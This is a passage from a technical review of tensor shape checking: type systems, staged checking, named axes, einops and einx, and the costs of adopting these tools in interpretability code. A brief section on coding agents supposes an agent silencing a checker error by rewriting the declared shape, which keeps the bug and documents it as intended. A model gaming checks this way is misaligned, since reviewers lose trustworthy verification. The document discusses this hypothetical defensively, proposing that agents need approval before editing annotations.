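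The question about branches matters because programmers often write shape checks as `if` statements, which some compilers can't handle. In another example, a program reshapes its input to 100 numbers and then tests whether the length is below 100. The tool runs the solver once with the condition and once with its negation. Only the negation has a solution, so the tool deletes the branch that can never run.

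For most operations, the constraints are equalities and simple linear formulas. Deciding whether these can be satisfied is NP-complete, so a solver can always find the answer in principle but may take a very long time. Reshaping also needs constraints on whether one product of sizes divides another, and Migeed and colleagues know of no result on whether an algorithm can always decide those. Only 3 of the 50 operations they support need divisibility constraints.

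They also limit tensors to four axes, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of tensors whose axis count is unknown. This limit would be awkward for interpretability, because a recording with batch, position, head and feature axes already uses all four, and stacking recordings from several layers adds a fifth.

Migeed and colleagues proved that the solutions of the constraints correspond one to one with the program's migrations, so if the constraints have no solution, the program has no valid annotation. They also proved that more precise solutions give more precise annotations. The proof covers a small language with variables, addition, reshaping and convolution, and doesn't guarantee anything about running the program. They left out runtime checks because of the overhead, so a program with unknown sizes can pass the type checker and still crash.

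The experiments on annotation questions used four programs. The tool found that a small program with a shape mismatch had no valid annotation, and that the two-convolution program could not be annotated with a number for every size. Each of these answers took at most 0.05 seconds. The tool also found complete annotations for two image models, AlexNet in 2 seconds and ResNet50 in 5 seconds. With extra arithmetic conditions, ResNet50 took 347 seconds.

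They tested branch removal by adding their method to two PyTorch tools, HFTracer and TorchDynamo:

| Models | Tool | Branches before | Branches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert, Roberta, MegatronBert, Electra, MobileBert | HFTracer | 3 each | 0 |
| XGLM | HFTracer | 5 | 0 |
| XGLM | TorchDynamo | 5 | 0 |
| Marian, MarianMT | TorchDynamo | 44 each | 26 |
| M2M100 | TorchDynamo | 47 | 22 |
| BlenderBot | TorchDynamo | 35 | 19 |

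HFTracer can already remove all of these branches by running the model on one input, but the result is valid only for that input. With the new method, Bert, Roberta and MegatronBert needed no conditions on the input, and Electra and MobileBert needed only the number of axes. In the TorchDynamo tests, the researchers had to pass conditions between program fragments by hand and stopped after removing at least 40% of the branches. Some branches hit a five-minute time limit.

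This is good evidence that the method can handle real language models, but the tests show little about how well it finds bugs, because the only two mistakes in them were in small programs the researchers wrote themselves.

### Calculating shapes in an earlier stage

The staged system, published in April 2026, avoids proofs and solvers by checking shapes only once the sizes are known. It divides a program into two stages. Stage 0 calculates the shapes, checks them and generates code for those exact sizes. Stage 1 runs this code on the data.

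Take the stacking example again, with a 4 by 5 matrix A, a 2 by 3 matrix B and a 1 by 3 matrix C, so m = 2 and k = 1:

| Stage 0 step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rows in the stack, (m + k) + m | 5 |
| Columns declared for A, k + 2m | 5 |
| Compare the two numbers | Equal |
| Generate the multiplication | Code for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 3 matrix |

The programmer doesn't have to prove that the two formulas are always equal, because stage 0 only checks that 5 equals 5. This avoids false alarms about shapes, but the check covers only the sizes in use. If the programmer had mistakenly written k + m² instead of k + 2m, the check would pass for m = 2 and fail for m = 3. The system's developers therefore recommend it for people running particular computations. Someone writing a library needs code that works for all sizes, and could only test it by running stage 0 with many random sizes.

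The developers proved that if stage 0 produces code, running that code can't cause a shape mismatch. The code either returns a value or runs forever. This guarantee is stronger than GraTen's because no assertions remain that could fail during the computation. The proof assumes that the built-in functions match their declared types, and the guarantee applies only if the inputs have the sizes that stage 0 used.

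If the size of the data in a file isn't known in advance, the program can load the data first, then generate code for that size and run it. A mismatch can still stop the program, but usually before the heavy computation starts.

The developers built a prototype language called Horsea, which infers most of the size arguments and assigns each part of a program to a stage. They ported ten OCaml-Torch example programs to it by hand, and its checker could verify their shapes. This shows that the language can express ordinary neural networks, but a safety team would have to rewrite its Python code to use it.

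### PyTorch code in Lean 4

*CheckedShapes*, a University of Washington course project by Pock, Taruno and Xu, tried to bring dependent types to existing PyTorch code. It translated annotated Python almost line by line into Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker with dependent types. Lean was then supposed to prove automatically that the shapes fit.

They had little trouble writing types for tensor operations, but they couldn't get Lean to check them automatically. PyTorch's matrix multiplication accepts extra axes at the front, such as a batch axis. If v is a list of any number of such axes, the type is:

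```
for all v, m, n, d:
    Tensor (v, m, n) → Tensor (v, n, d) → Tensor (v, m, d)
```

For tensors of shapes (3, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 5), a person can easily see that v is the single axis 3 and that m = 2, n = 4 and d = 5. Lean's type checker doesn't split the shapes this way, so it rejected even simple multiplications.

Pock and colleagues then tried to have Lean prove, as a separate statement, that such a split exists. The usual tool for automatic proof search, aesop, failed even for shapes (2, 3) and (3, 4), where v is empty, although they had given it the only fact it needed, that adding an empty list to the front of (2, 3) leaves it unchanged. Aesop wasn't designed to find the values that make a statement true. The task is manageable if each operation accepts a fixed number of axes, but much PyTorch code relies on operations that accept any number.

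The tool could verify only programs whose annotations already had the form the proof required, so Pock and colleagues couldn't test it on known bugs. They concluded that type systems are poorly suited to shape checking and that whole-program analysis, as in Pythia, suits it better. That seems too broad a conclusion to draw from one project. Their difficulties came mostly from Lean's general-purpose proof search, which leaves open the possibility of a solver built for lists of axis sizes. Pyrefly handles many PyTorch operations within a type checker by calculating the output shapes directly.

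### What the theorems rule out

The table shows how the designs handle some of the earlier mistakes. The dependent types in the second column use symbols for sizes, as in the `normalize` example, and their type for subtraction allows broadcasting.

| Mistake | Dependent types | GraTen | Gradual types for PyTorch | Staged types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) matrix times (6, 3) matrix | Error | Error | Error | Error in stage 0 |
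| Transposed 12 by 12 table | Error | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Maximum over problems instead of attempts (3 problems, 2 attempts), result declared as one value per problem | Error | Assertion fails | Passes | Error in stage 0 |
| The same maximum, but the function returns only the final average | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Predictions (3,) minus targets (3, 1), then averaged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
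| Formula B for explained variance | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All four designs catch incompatible sizes when the sizes are known, but the three newer systems miss the transposed table. GraTen and the staged system compare 12 with 12 and find no mismatch. In Migeed and colleagues' system, sizes have no names, so a programmer can't declare that the result keeps the order of the input's axes. Pyrefly has no such theorem but catches the mistake. Stage 0 of the staged system needs no data, so a user could also catch the mistake by running that stage with made-up sizes, as jaxtyc does.

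Detecting the maximum over the wrong axis depends heavily on declaring the result's shape. If there were three attempts instead of two, GraTen and the staged system would miss the mistake even with that declaration, as jaxtyping does, but dependent types would still catch it. Migeed and colleagues' core language has annotations for inputs but not for results, so their tool would detect the mistake only if a later operation required a different shape.

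The subtraction passes because all of these systems can give broadcasting a valid type. The program that reports an error of 12/9 for a perfect model has no shape failure, so it doesn't contradict any of the theorems.

For explained variance, formulas A and B have the same type, with N samples and D dimensions:

```
for all N, D:  Mat N D → Mat N D → number
```

A proof that the code has no shape errors therefore holds for both. Such a proof would also hold for METR's fit both with and without the penalty. Lean could in principle check a proof that a program calculates formula A, but someone would first have to state formula A as the definition.

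## Named axes and index notation

Shape annotations and type systems check code that still refers to axes by position. In `effects.mean(0)`, the 0 stands for whichever axis comes first, and a checker can at best confirm that the result has the expected shape. Programmers can avoid positions in two ways.

In named-tensor libraries such as xarray, Haliax and Penzai (2024), tensors store the names of their axes, which carry over from one operation to the next. In index notation, which includes einsum, einops and einx, the programmer names the axes in each operation with a pattern such as `"layer head -> head"`, and those names apply only to that operation.

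### A tensor without an axis order

Chiang, Rush and Barak (2021), in *Named Tensor Notation*, define a named tensor formally in four steps:

- An axis is a name with a set of indices, such as "layer" with the indices 0 to 11.
- A record is a set of named indices in which no name repeats, such as {layer(9), head(6)}.
- A shape is a set of axes with different names, such as layer[12] × head[12].
- A named tensor is a function that assigns a number to every record its shape allows.

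Sets have no order, so {layer(9), head(6)} and {head(6), layer(9)} are the same record and give the same number. An ordinary tensor uses an ordered pair as the index, so (9, 6) and (6, 9) are different entries, and an accidental transpose can put the value for head 9.6 of GPT-2 small under 6.9.

A table with two layers and two heads shows what this means for averages:

| | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
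| Layer 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | 4 | 10 |

The average over layers is 2 for head 0 and 6 for head 1. `effects.mean(0)` returns these numbers if layers come first in the tensor. If heads come first, the same line averages over heads and returns 1 and 7. In xarray, the order makes no difference:

```python
effects = xr.DataArray(values, dims=("layer", "head"))
effects.mean("layer")                             # 2 and 6
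effects.transpose("head", "layer").mean("layer")  # 2 and 6
```

The same code works on the 12 by 12 table and gives one average per head with the axes in either order. xarray finds the axis by name rather than size, so it avoids the problem jaxtyping had when both sizes were 12.

The names are correct only if the line that assigns them lists the axes in the right order. If the first axis of `values` were heads, `dims=("layer", "head")` would mislabel both axes, and every later average would be wrong. Still, the programmer only has to check that one line against the library's documentation, rather than every reduction in the script.

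Names also make some mistakes easier to see. In the earlier example of three problems with two attempts each, `results.max("attempt").mean("problem")` gives the correct 2/3. Swapping the names to `results.max("problem").mean("attempt")` still runs but gives 1, which is wrong. A reviewer can spot this mistake without knowing how the program stores the table.

### Attention in both notations

In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all vectors. The model compares a token's query with the keys to decide how much of each value to copy. Papers usually write this with matrices:

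Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Here d is the number of features in a query or key, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Chiang and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't label its axes. It doesn't show whether the product sums over tokens or features, or whether the weights add up to 1 over the queries or the keys. With 64 tokens and 64 features per head, QᵀK has the same shape as QKᵀ, so a program that used the wrong product would still run.

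Their version for a single query looks like this, with their subscripts in square brackets:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax[seq](Q ·[key] K ÷ √|key|) ·[seq] V

The axis "seq" holds the tokens, "key" the features of queries and keys, and "val" the features of values. Q has the axis key, K has seq and key, and V has seq and val. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Q ·[key] K multiplies matching features and adds up the products, which leaves one score per token.
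2. Dividing by √|key|, the square root of the number of features, rescales the scores.
3. softmax[seq] turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 over the tokens.
4. ·[seq] V multiplies each token's value by its weight and sums over the tokens, which leaves one vector with the axis val.

The definition extends to larger tensors by lifting, which means applying a function once for every index of any extra axis. If Q has an extra axis seq′ for the query tokens, the same formula returns one vector per query. If all three inputs have a "heads" axis, the formula computes every attention head.

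Softmax returns a tensor of the same shape whichever axis it works along, so shape annotations can't catch a softmax over queries instead of keys. Suppose two queries have identical scores, matching the first of two keys strongly and the second weakly. A softmax over keys gives the first key most of the weight for both queries, but a softmax over queries gives 1/2 everywhere because the two queries' scores are the same. Named axes don't rule out this mistake, but they make it easier to notice, because the programmer would have to write "query" instead of "key" rather than −3 instead of −2.

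Normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard mean and variance, have the same problem. According to Chiang and colleagues, PyTorch's documentation describes several kinds with the same equation, although they average over different axes.

### Broadcasting by name

Named-tensor libraries match two tensors' axes by name, require matching axes to have the same size, and expand each tensor along any axis that only the other has. Haliax's documentation gives preventing accidental broadcasting as a reason for this. This is the kind of bug that gave a perfect model an error of 12/9 by expanding two vectors into a table.

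With named axes, those predictions have the axis "example", and the targets have "example" and a "column" axis of size 1. The "example" axes align, so the subtraction gives three differences, all 0. Subtracting each prompt's average from a table of 64 prompts by 64 features also works, because the averages have a "prompt" axis that aligns with the table's.

However, a misspelled name can cause the same accident. einx's *Named tensor notation* gives the example of adding a tensor with the axis "tokens" to one with the axis "token". The library treats them as different axes and returns a table. If a programmer names the predictions' axis "example" and the targets' axis "examples", the subtraction again gives a 3 by 3 table and an error of 12/9.

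Haliax guards against this by requiring two tensors to share at least one axis name, unless one of them is a scalar. Anyone who wants the full table has to add the missing axis explicitly. The rule doesn't help if the tensors also share a correctly named axis, such as "batch". Penzai has no such rule, and its tutorial uses the expansion on purpose to build masks.

Giving two unrelated axes the same name can produce a wrong result with the correct shape. In a transformer, queries and keys often come from the same text, so a programmer might call the token axis "position" in both. For a text of 10 tokens, the query-key product then compares each token only with itself and gives 10 scores instead of 100. The softmax and the sum over "position" leave a single vector for the whole text. When the transformer adds this vector to the layer's input, which does have a "position" axis, broadcasting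 copies it to all 10 tokens, so the final shape is correct. Penzai's tutorial avoids the clash by naming the axes "query_seq" and "key_seq".

| Axes of the two tensors | Penzai | Haliax |
|---|---|---|
| "example"; "example" and a "column" of size 1 | Correct | Correct |
| "example"; "examples" | Unintended table | Error |
| "batch" and "token"; "batch" and "tokens" | Unintended extra axis | Unintended extra axis |
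| Queries and keys that both use "position" | Wrong values | Wrong values |

Misspellings in a reduction are less dangerous, because Haliax raises an error if a tensor has no axis with the given name. Haliax also lets programmers define an axis once, as in `Token = hax.Axis("token", 10)`, and reuse the object, so misspelling the variable `Token` later normally causes a Python error.

### Patterns that last for one call

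NumPy introduced einsum in 2011, and PyTorch has its own version. The call `einsum("ij,jk->ik", x, y)` multiplies the matrices x and y. The function sums over any letter that appears only to the left of the arrow, here j. The einops library allows whole words as names, adds other reductions such as means and maxima, and uses parentheses to split or merge axes. For example, `rearrange(x, "b t (h f) -> b h t f", h=12)` divides 768 features into 12 heads and moves the head axis in front of the token axis.

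These patterns help prevent an error that jaxtyping, jaxtyc and Pyrefly all miss, which is using a reshape in place of a transpose. Transposing a table with the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 gives the rows 1, 4; 2, 5; and 3, 6. Reshaping it to three rows of two gives 1, 2; 3, 4; and 5, 6. In einops, `"a b -> b a"` always transposes, and splitting or merging axes takes parentheses, so a programmer is unlikely to write one when they mean the other. The order inside the parentheses still matters, because `(h f)` and `(f h)` both produce 768 features but in a different order.

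A pattern only gives temporary names to positions, as in this average:

```python
einops.reduce(effects, "layer head -> head", "mean")
```

If heads come first in the tensor, einops still treats the first axis as "layer" and averages over heads. For the small table above, it returns 1 and 7. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads, it returns 12 numbers, which is the expected count. For a model with 24 layers and 16 heads, it returns 24 numbers instead of 16, without an error. Adding `layer=24` to the call would catch this mistake, but adding `layer=12` for GPT-2 small would not.

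einops also doesn't compare the patterns in different calls. One line can call an axis "layer" and the next can call the same axis "head". The pattern records what the programmer believed about the order, which helps a reader who knows the actual order.

The einsum function can multiply tensors, but neither it nor einops can subtract them. A programmer who uses both would still calculate prediction errors with ordinary broadcasting.

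### einx

Fervers, Bullinger and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Just Vectorization*, present einx, which extends index notation to any tensor operation. They start from the observation that most tensor operations repeat a small operation along the remaining axes. Matrix multiplication, for example, is a dot product for each row i of x and each column k of y:

```
z[i, k] = dot(x[i, :], y[:, k])
```

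In einx, this becomes:

```python
einx.dot("i [j], [j] k -> i k", x, y)
```

The square brackets mark the axis that each dot product uses, and einx repeats the operation over the other axes. The same rules apply to softmax, looking up entries, and subtraction. `einx.subtract("n, n -> n", predictions, targets)` would prevent the 12/9 error, because the targets have two axes and the pattern allows them only one.

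Fervers and colleagues also show a typo in matrix multiplication that einsum accepts: `"ij,ik->ik"` instead of `"ij,jk->ik"`. If x has rows [1, 2] and [3, 4] and y is the identity matrix, the correct product is x. The mistyped pattern instead multiplies each row of y by the sum of the matching row of x, giving [3, 0] and [0, 7]. `einx.dot` rejects the pattern because it doesn't describe a dot product. einsum would also raise an error if the two matrices had different numbers of rows.

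In a larger example, multi-head attention takes three lines in einx, compared with seven using einsum and einops. The einx version also names the axis for the softmax, whereas the other version uses `axis=-2`. In three timing tests, the first einx call took about 7 to 24 milliseconds longer than calling NumPy directly, and later calls took less than 0.1 milliseconds longer.

These examples show that einx catches some typos, but the paper doesn't measure how often programmers make them or whether einx users make fewer mistakes. It does report how many researchers' code repositories use older tools. Of 11,898 repositories linked from papers at major machine learning and computer vision conferences, about 35% used einsum and 21% used einops, while no named-tensor library reached 1%. Many researchers evidently find index notation convenient, though that could be because it is shorter.

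einx also shares the main weakness of einops. `einx.mean("[layer] head", effects)` averages over heads if they come first in the tensor. Fervers and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas, so that the library compares the words in a pattern with names stored in the tensor. They cite Haliax, which has a version of einsum for named tensors. Not every pattern in Haliax works by name, however. `hax.rearrange(x, "b e -> e b")` accepts a tensor with the axes "batch" and "embed", so b and e just stand for the first and second axis.

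### Renaming and positional libraries

Fervers and colleagues object that named tensors require frequent renaming and fit poorly with the rest of scientific Python. einx's documentation gives the example of a stack of layers, each of which multiplies activations with the axis "channel" by weights with the axes "channel_in" and "channel_out". The result has the axis "channel_out", but the next layer's input must have the axis "channel", so the program has to rename the axis every time. Positional code avoids this by keeping the features in the last position. The same renaming occurs in Chiang and colleagues' notation, where a layer's output temporarily has the axis layer′.

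Named axes fit poorly with libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, which mainly identify axes by position. Someone has to write a named version of each function, or the program has to remove the names before a call and restore them afterward. Haliax provides named versions of common functions, but not of every function.

Penzai avoids most of this work. In its approach, `untag` turns a named axis back into a positional one, `nmap` makes an ordinary JAX function repeat over all the axes that still have names, and `tag` names the axes of the result:

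```python
weights = nmap(jax.nn.softmax)(scores.untag("key_seq")).tag("key_seq")
```

The softmax function receives a plain vector each time, so it has only one axis to work along. Penzai's *named_axes* explains that this makes named versions of the JAX functions unnecessary. A layer can also tag its output "channel" straight away, which takes care of the renaming.

The disadvantage is that positions matter again wherever the program removes names. The code in Penzai's tutorial splits an axis of size 12 into two by untagging it, reshaping it to (3, 4) and tagging the new axes "foo" and "bar". Swapping the two names would mislabel both axes without raising an error.

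einx's documentation raises two more objections. One is that the programmer no longer controls the order of axes in memory, which can affect speed. This seems minor, since Haliax's developers report that it is typically about as fast as plain JAX. In one GPT-2 implementation, setting the order by hand made small models 5% faster.

Named-tensor code doesn't show all the axes a tensor has. After `softmax(weights, axis="key")`, a reader knows that `weights` has a "key" axis but has to trace earlier lines to find the rest. Index notation is better here because its pattern lists the axes on the same line. Annotating each function's inputs and outputs would help with named tensors, as it does with positional code.

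### The end of PyTorch's named tensors

PyTorch had its own named tensors from 2019 to 2026, which were more conservative about aligning axes than those in Haliax or Penzai. PyTorch's *Named Tensors* (2019) explains that addition still lined up axes from the right and then compared their names. Adding a layer-by-head table to a head-by-layer table therefore caused an error, even with 12 layers and 12 heads. To align the axes by name, a programmer had to use `align_as`.

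In PyTorch, an axis without a name matched any other axis, much as unannotated code passes a gradual type checker. This mattered because names were easy to lose. PyTorch ignored them when it calculated gradients, and they didn't work with its standard neural network layers or with selecting entries by index.

In the forum thread *Status of named tensors*, a user reported that even `permute`, which reorders axes, failed on a named tensor. The workaround given in the error message was to drop the names, reorder the axes and then put the names back, at which point someone could attach them in the wrong order. The user was reconsidering the feature because every second operation seemed to need such a workaround, and someone replied recommending einops.

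In another thread, *Cons of using named tensors*, a user blamed the incomplete implementation for the low uptake and added that most machine learning code doesn't need to reorder axes. Interpretability code needs to more often, because it rearranges recorded activations by layer, head and position. Later, in *Reviving Named Tensors*, a volunteer offered to start fixing the open bugs and asked whether the maintainers still wanted the feature.

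PyTorch (2026) announced in July that version 2.13 had removed named tensors, which had never left the prototype stage, "to cut overhead and code bloat". According to the release notes, users should track the order of axes by position instead. The same release added an einops-style `rearrange` function to one of PyTorch's public modules.

This history supports the objection about positional libraries, since PyTorch has a huge number of operations and named tensors never worked with enough of them. It doesn't show whether names prevent mistakes, because few people used named tensors and those who did had to keep removing the names.

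### Names in interpretability code

Penzai, a toolkit for interpreting, visualizing and editing neural networks, supports named axes. In a notebook, it displays a tensor as a picture with each axis named, so a researcher could see at once whether a table runs by layer or by head. It also looks up entries by axis name, using an index like a record in Chiang and colleagues' definition. For example, `effects[{"layer": 9, "head": 6}]` returns the value for head 9.6 whatever the storage order.

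Naming an axis identifies which one is being indexed but doesn't ensure that the index is in range. An example in Penzai's tutorial uses index 3 on an axis of size 3, where the last valid index is 2. When an index is too large, JAX normally uses the last valid one instead of raising an error, so the example would probably return the entry at index 2.

Penzai and Haliax require JAX, while TransformerLens uses PyTorch. A researcher with PyTorch code can still copy finished results, such as a table of effects by layer and head, into xarray before averaging or plotting them. Evaluation scores by model, task and attempt suit xarray even better, since they are usually small tables that don't need gradients.

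For work in PyTorch, Nanda and Smith recommend einops for rearranging a single tensor and einsum for multiplying tensors. They warn newcomers that without these tools "you will hurt yourself", but they base this on experience and give no error counts. The advice is plausible for reshapes and multiplications, where a pattern makes the programmer state which axis goes where. It would not have helped with the transposed 12 by 12 table, because `"layer head -> head"` accepts that table with its axes in either order.

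## What adoption costs and who has adopted

Much of the case for shape checking is based on experience, as is the advice to use einops. Nobody seems to have measured how many silent errors shape checking would prevent in interpretability or evaluation code. The closest evidence comes from studies of crashes, of silent errors in training programs, and of ordinary type checkers, which can distinguish numbers from text but don't check tensor shapes.

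### How common shape errors are

Wu et al. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Tensor Shape Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, call shape faults the most common faults in programs that use deep learning libraries. But all 146 faulty programs in their collection crash, so the collection can't show how often a shape mistake produces a wrong number instead.

Notebook crashes give a lower estimate. In *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?*, Wang, Meijer and colleagues (2024) collected 92,542 crashes from public notebooks and classified a sample of 746 by hand. Shape mismatches made up 5.5% of the sample and failed broadcasts another 1.6%, together about 7%, compared with 17.8% for undefined variables. The sample contains only error messages left in shared notebooks, so it misses mismatches that researchers fixed before rerunning the cell.

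Silent errors are harder to collect, and the samples are small. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing PyTorch models, sorts 28 reproduced PyTorch bug reports. Thirteen raise an exception, six are questions rather than bugs, and nine are silent, so about 40% of the actual bugs give no error message. One of the nine is an accuracy computed on broadcast tensors, the kind of mistake that made a perfect probe score 50% in the discussion of jaxtyping. A shape annotation could catch this bug, but not two of the others, in which every shape is correct: one program never resets a running loss, and the other shuffles inputs and labels separately.

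Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced 20 silent training errors and ran several detectors on them. The detector that used PyTea-style shape constraints found one, in which a library's image processor returned only the first item of each batch, so the model trained on a fraction of its data. The errors it missed included a faulty driver that lost data between GPUs and a missing call to reset the gradients.

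The figures of one in nine and one in 20 are rough guides at best. Jiang and colleagues sought errors with varied causes rather than a random sample, and their shape detector had no annotations showing what the programmer intended. Both samples also come from training code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) lists earlier studies of silent bugs in TensorFlow, Keras and users' PyTorch programs, but none specifically about safety research.

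Public records probably also miss some kinds of mistakes. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, analyzed 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum posts, then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The interviews added a variety of faults absent from the public sources.

### What ordinary type checkers catch

In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the lines the fix changed, and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript. Each checker detected 60 of the bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 18.5%).

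Their introductory example resembles unintended broadcasting. A function meant to add two numbers receives 3 and the text "0", and JavaScript converts the 3 to text and returns "30" without an error. Declaring both arguments as numbers exposes the mistake. But 78% of the bugs that neither checker could detect were mistakes in implementing the specification, a group that would include Formula B for explained variance.

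Khan, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 210 Python projects with the type checker mypy in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (2021). They counted a bug as detectable only if the same annotations caused an error in the faulty version but not in the fixed one. Mypy could have prevented 15% of the defects that needed a code fix, or 11% of all defects.

These figures probably understate the benefit in daily work, because testing and review had already removed the easier bugs. They may also overstate it, because the researchers knew where each bug was before they wrote the annotations. Checkers find fewer bugs in code without annotations. In *The Power of Types* (2024), a type checker detected 4.95% of real bugs in unannotated Python programs. *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?* (Asare and Nadi, 2026) cites another experiment, by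 Xu and colleagues, in which adding annotations raised the number of detected bugs from 14 to 29 out of 40.

Static tools miss many errors, even ones that clearly involve types. Oh and Oh (2024), in *Towards Effective Static Type-Error Detection for Python*, collected 68 type errors from open-source projects. Existing tools together detected 16, and their own tool detected 34.

These experiments can't provide a detection rate for safety research, because their checkers don't distinguish (N,) from (N, 1) and their samples contain only bugs that someone noticed and fixed. Khan and colleagues' method would still be a good start. Someone could take the version of a library such as SAELens before each bug fix, add shape annotations, and count the errors that jaxtyping or Pyrefly reports. The count would leave out errors that nobody has found yet, which matter most here.

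### The time that annotations take

In *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, 97 developers chose physical units, such as meters per second, for variables in robotics programs they had never seen. They chose correctly 51% of the time, and a correct annotation took about two minutes on average. Researchers who annotate their own code should do better, since they know what each axis means.

If a tool enforces shape annotations, a wrong one is less harmful than a wrong unit because it usually stops the program on the first call. But if the axes have equal sizes, listing them in the wrong order raises no error and misleads the next reader.

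The number of annotations depends on the tool. Verma and Su count 16 annotated lines in a 36-line example for Ariadne, the analyzer that Pythia builds on, which would take about half an hour at two minutes each. jaxtyping and Pyrefly need fewer because programmers mostly annotate the inputs and outputs of functions. Gao and colleagues measured the time it takes to add enough annotations to expose one bug when the surrounding code needs no further work. It averaged about four minutes with Flow and five with TypeScript.

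There seem to be no published measurements of how much typeguard or beartype slows down interpretability code. A jaxtyping check reads a tensor's shape and data type but not its entries, so the time per call shouldn't grow with the size of the tensor. Assuming a check takes 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 calls would add one second, which is little compared with the time spent running a language model. Checking a small function that runs a million times would add 100 seconds. Timing a script with and without the checks would show the slowdown for a particular project.

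Some of the difficulty of adopting shape types comes from other tools. jaxtyping's developers say that flake8 and Ruff, two programs that look for suspicious Python code, report false errors on shape strings. Programmers can safely turn off the rule that complains about strings with several axes. A string with one axis triggers a different rule, which is worth keeping because it also finds undefined names. Programmers can avoid that false error by starting the string with a space, as in `Float[Array, " x"]`.

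Static shape checking needs more upkeep because someone has to update the operator rules whenever the library changes. jaxtyping's developers cite this "huge maintenance burden" as a reason not to attempt static checking. Pyrefly's developers maintain these rules for the main array libraries, but a laboratory with its own operators would have to write its own rules or accept gaps in checking. It would also have to handle some false alarms.

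Wang and colleagues trace 19.4% of crashes to the way notebooks run, mostly to cells run in the wrong order. Suppose a cell contains `acts = acts.mean(0)`, and `acts` has shape (8, 10, 64) for 8 prompts, 10 tokens and 64 features. The first run averages over prompts and leaves (10, 64). If the researcher runs the cell again, it averages over tokens and leaves (64,). A static checker that reads the cell once would infer (10, 64), but a jaxtyping check in the next function would catch the missing axis. If the cell transposes a 12 by 12 table instead, the second run restores the original order of the axes, and neither tool can detect the second run.

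### Coding agents

Coding agents greatly reduce the work of annotating, since they can add shapes to an analysis script while they write it. A person still has to review the shapes, and the experiment with physical units suggests that this review is less reliable than it looks. A single suggestion strongly affected developers' accuracy, improving it when right and reducing it when wrong. Showing developers three suggestions kept the benefit without the harm, so having an agent propose alternatives may help when the order of the axes is unclear.

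Agents can also run a checker after each change and respond to its errors. Pyrefly's developers evidently expect this use, since the project's *Archive* lists an April 2026 post on adding the checker to an agent's loop. Speed matters because an agent may run the checker dozens of times in a session. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) tested a related idea on programs that had failed with a shape mismatch. Giving a language model explicit shape information generally raised its success rate, though some programs then failed for another reason.

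A repair can satisfy the checker without being correct. An agent could silence the error in the faulty `normalize` function by changing the declared result to "head layer", which keeps the bug and documents it as intended. A team could reduce this risk by treating the annotations on important functions as part of the specification and requiring approval before an agent edits them.

That arrangement would also help reviewers handle the amount of code agents produce. A reviewer who can't read 2,000 lines of generated analysis can still read the declared inputs and outputs of its 30 main functions. This advantage is plausible but limited to shapes. An agent can annotate every shape correctly and still divide by the number of batches instead of the number of samples.

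### Enforced annotations and comments

Asare and Nadi found at least one type annotation in 83% of 11,021 Python libraries. In the median library that uses them, only about 20% of functions have any. In about 63% of libraries, developers favored annotating private functions over the public ones that users call. For an interpretability library, the public functions would be the better place to start, because researchers pass their own tensors to them.

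Annotations that no tool checks are like comments, and they can be wrong. Asare and Nadi cite a 2020 study in which only 15% of the repositories with annotations passed mypy without errors. Some of those errors may have been false alarms, but with so few repositories passing, many projects probably didn't check their annotations regularly.

PyTorch enforces its type annotations with Pyrefly, which it now runs on its main repository and on every proposed change. It also uses Pyrefly for the related projects Helion, TorchTitan and Ignite. In one benchmark, Pyrefly checked the repository in 5.5 seconds, compared with 50.6 for mypy. The switch from mypy also exposed numerous bugs, partly because mypy skips the bodies of functions without annotations unless set to strict mode. PyTorch's announcement describes ordinary type checking and doesn't mention shapes, so it is evidence that static type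 checking is practical for a large project, but not that shape checking works at that scale.

Google's Kauldron enforces shapes on functions that carry its `@typechecked` decorator. In one of its examples, a function returns a batch with 8 images and 7 labels, and the check stops the program.

Kauldron also recommends giving single-valued data, such as labels, a last axis of size 1. This looks risky, since a column of targets minus a plain list of predictions gave the 12/9 error. But if all such tensors in a project have the extra axis, they line up correctly, and the annotation `"*b 1"` rejects most that lack it. (A plain list with one entry would still pass, because `*b` can match zero axes.)

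Adoption is less clear among the libraries that safety researchers use most. TransformerLens documents the axes of many of its activations, which helps readers but doesn't stop a program from passing axes in the wrong order. Nobody appears to have published a survey of which shape annotations are checked at runtime in SAELens, the model-inspection library nnsight, the evaluation framework Inspect or the ARENA alignment engineering course. Someone who depends on one of these can look for a runtime checker in its test settings, or pass a tensor with an extra axis to an annotated function and see whether it raises an error.

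Very little is public about laboratories' internal code, and their papers would look the same whether or not they checked tensor shapes. For example, Anthropic described the bug that marked every neuron as dead but not the code behind it, so outsiders can't tell what checks the program had.

### Other uses of the same hour

Writing annotations takes time that a team could use for other checks. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can reliably catch every silent bug, so a team has to choose among partial methods.

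The best first check for a metric is usually a test on data with a known answer, like the small examples for explained variance and METR's fit. Such a test can take less than an hour to write and can catch errors that leave every shape correct.

Independent replication takes longer but can catch mistakes that the original programmer wouldn't think to test for, such as the missing mean in Heimersheim's code. *TTrace* (2025) automates a similar comparison for multi-GPU training by checking the program against a trusted reference. It found all 11 known silent bugs in its test and three new ones. In some of the known bugs, an operation received input with the right shape but the wrong scale.

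Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, infers rules from programs that already work:

1. It records a correct program's function calls and the changes to its model and optimizer, the component that updates the weights.
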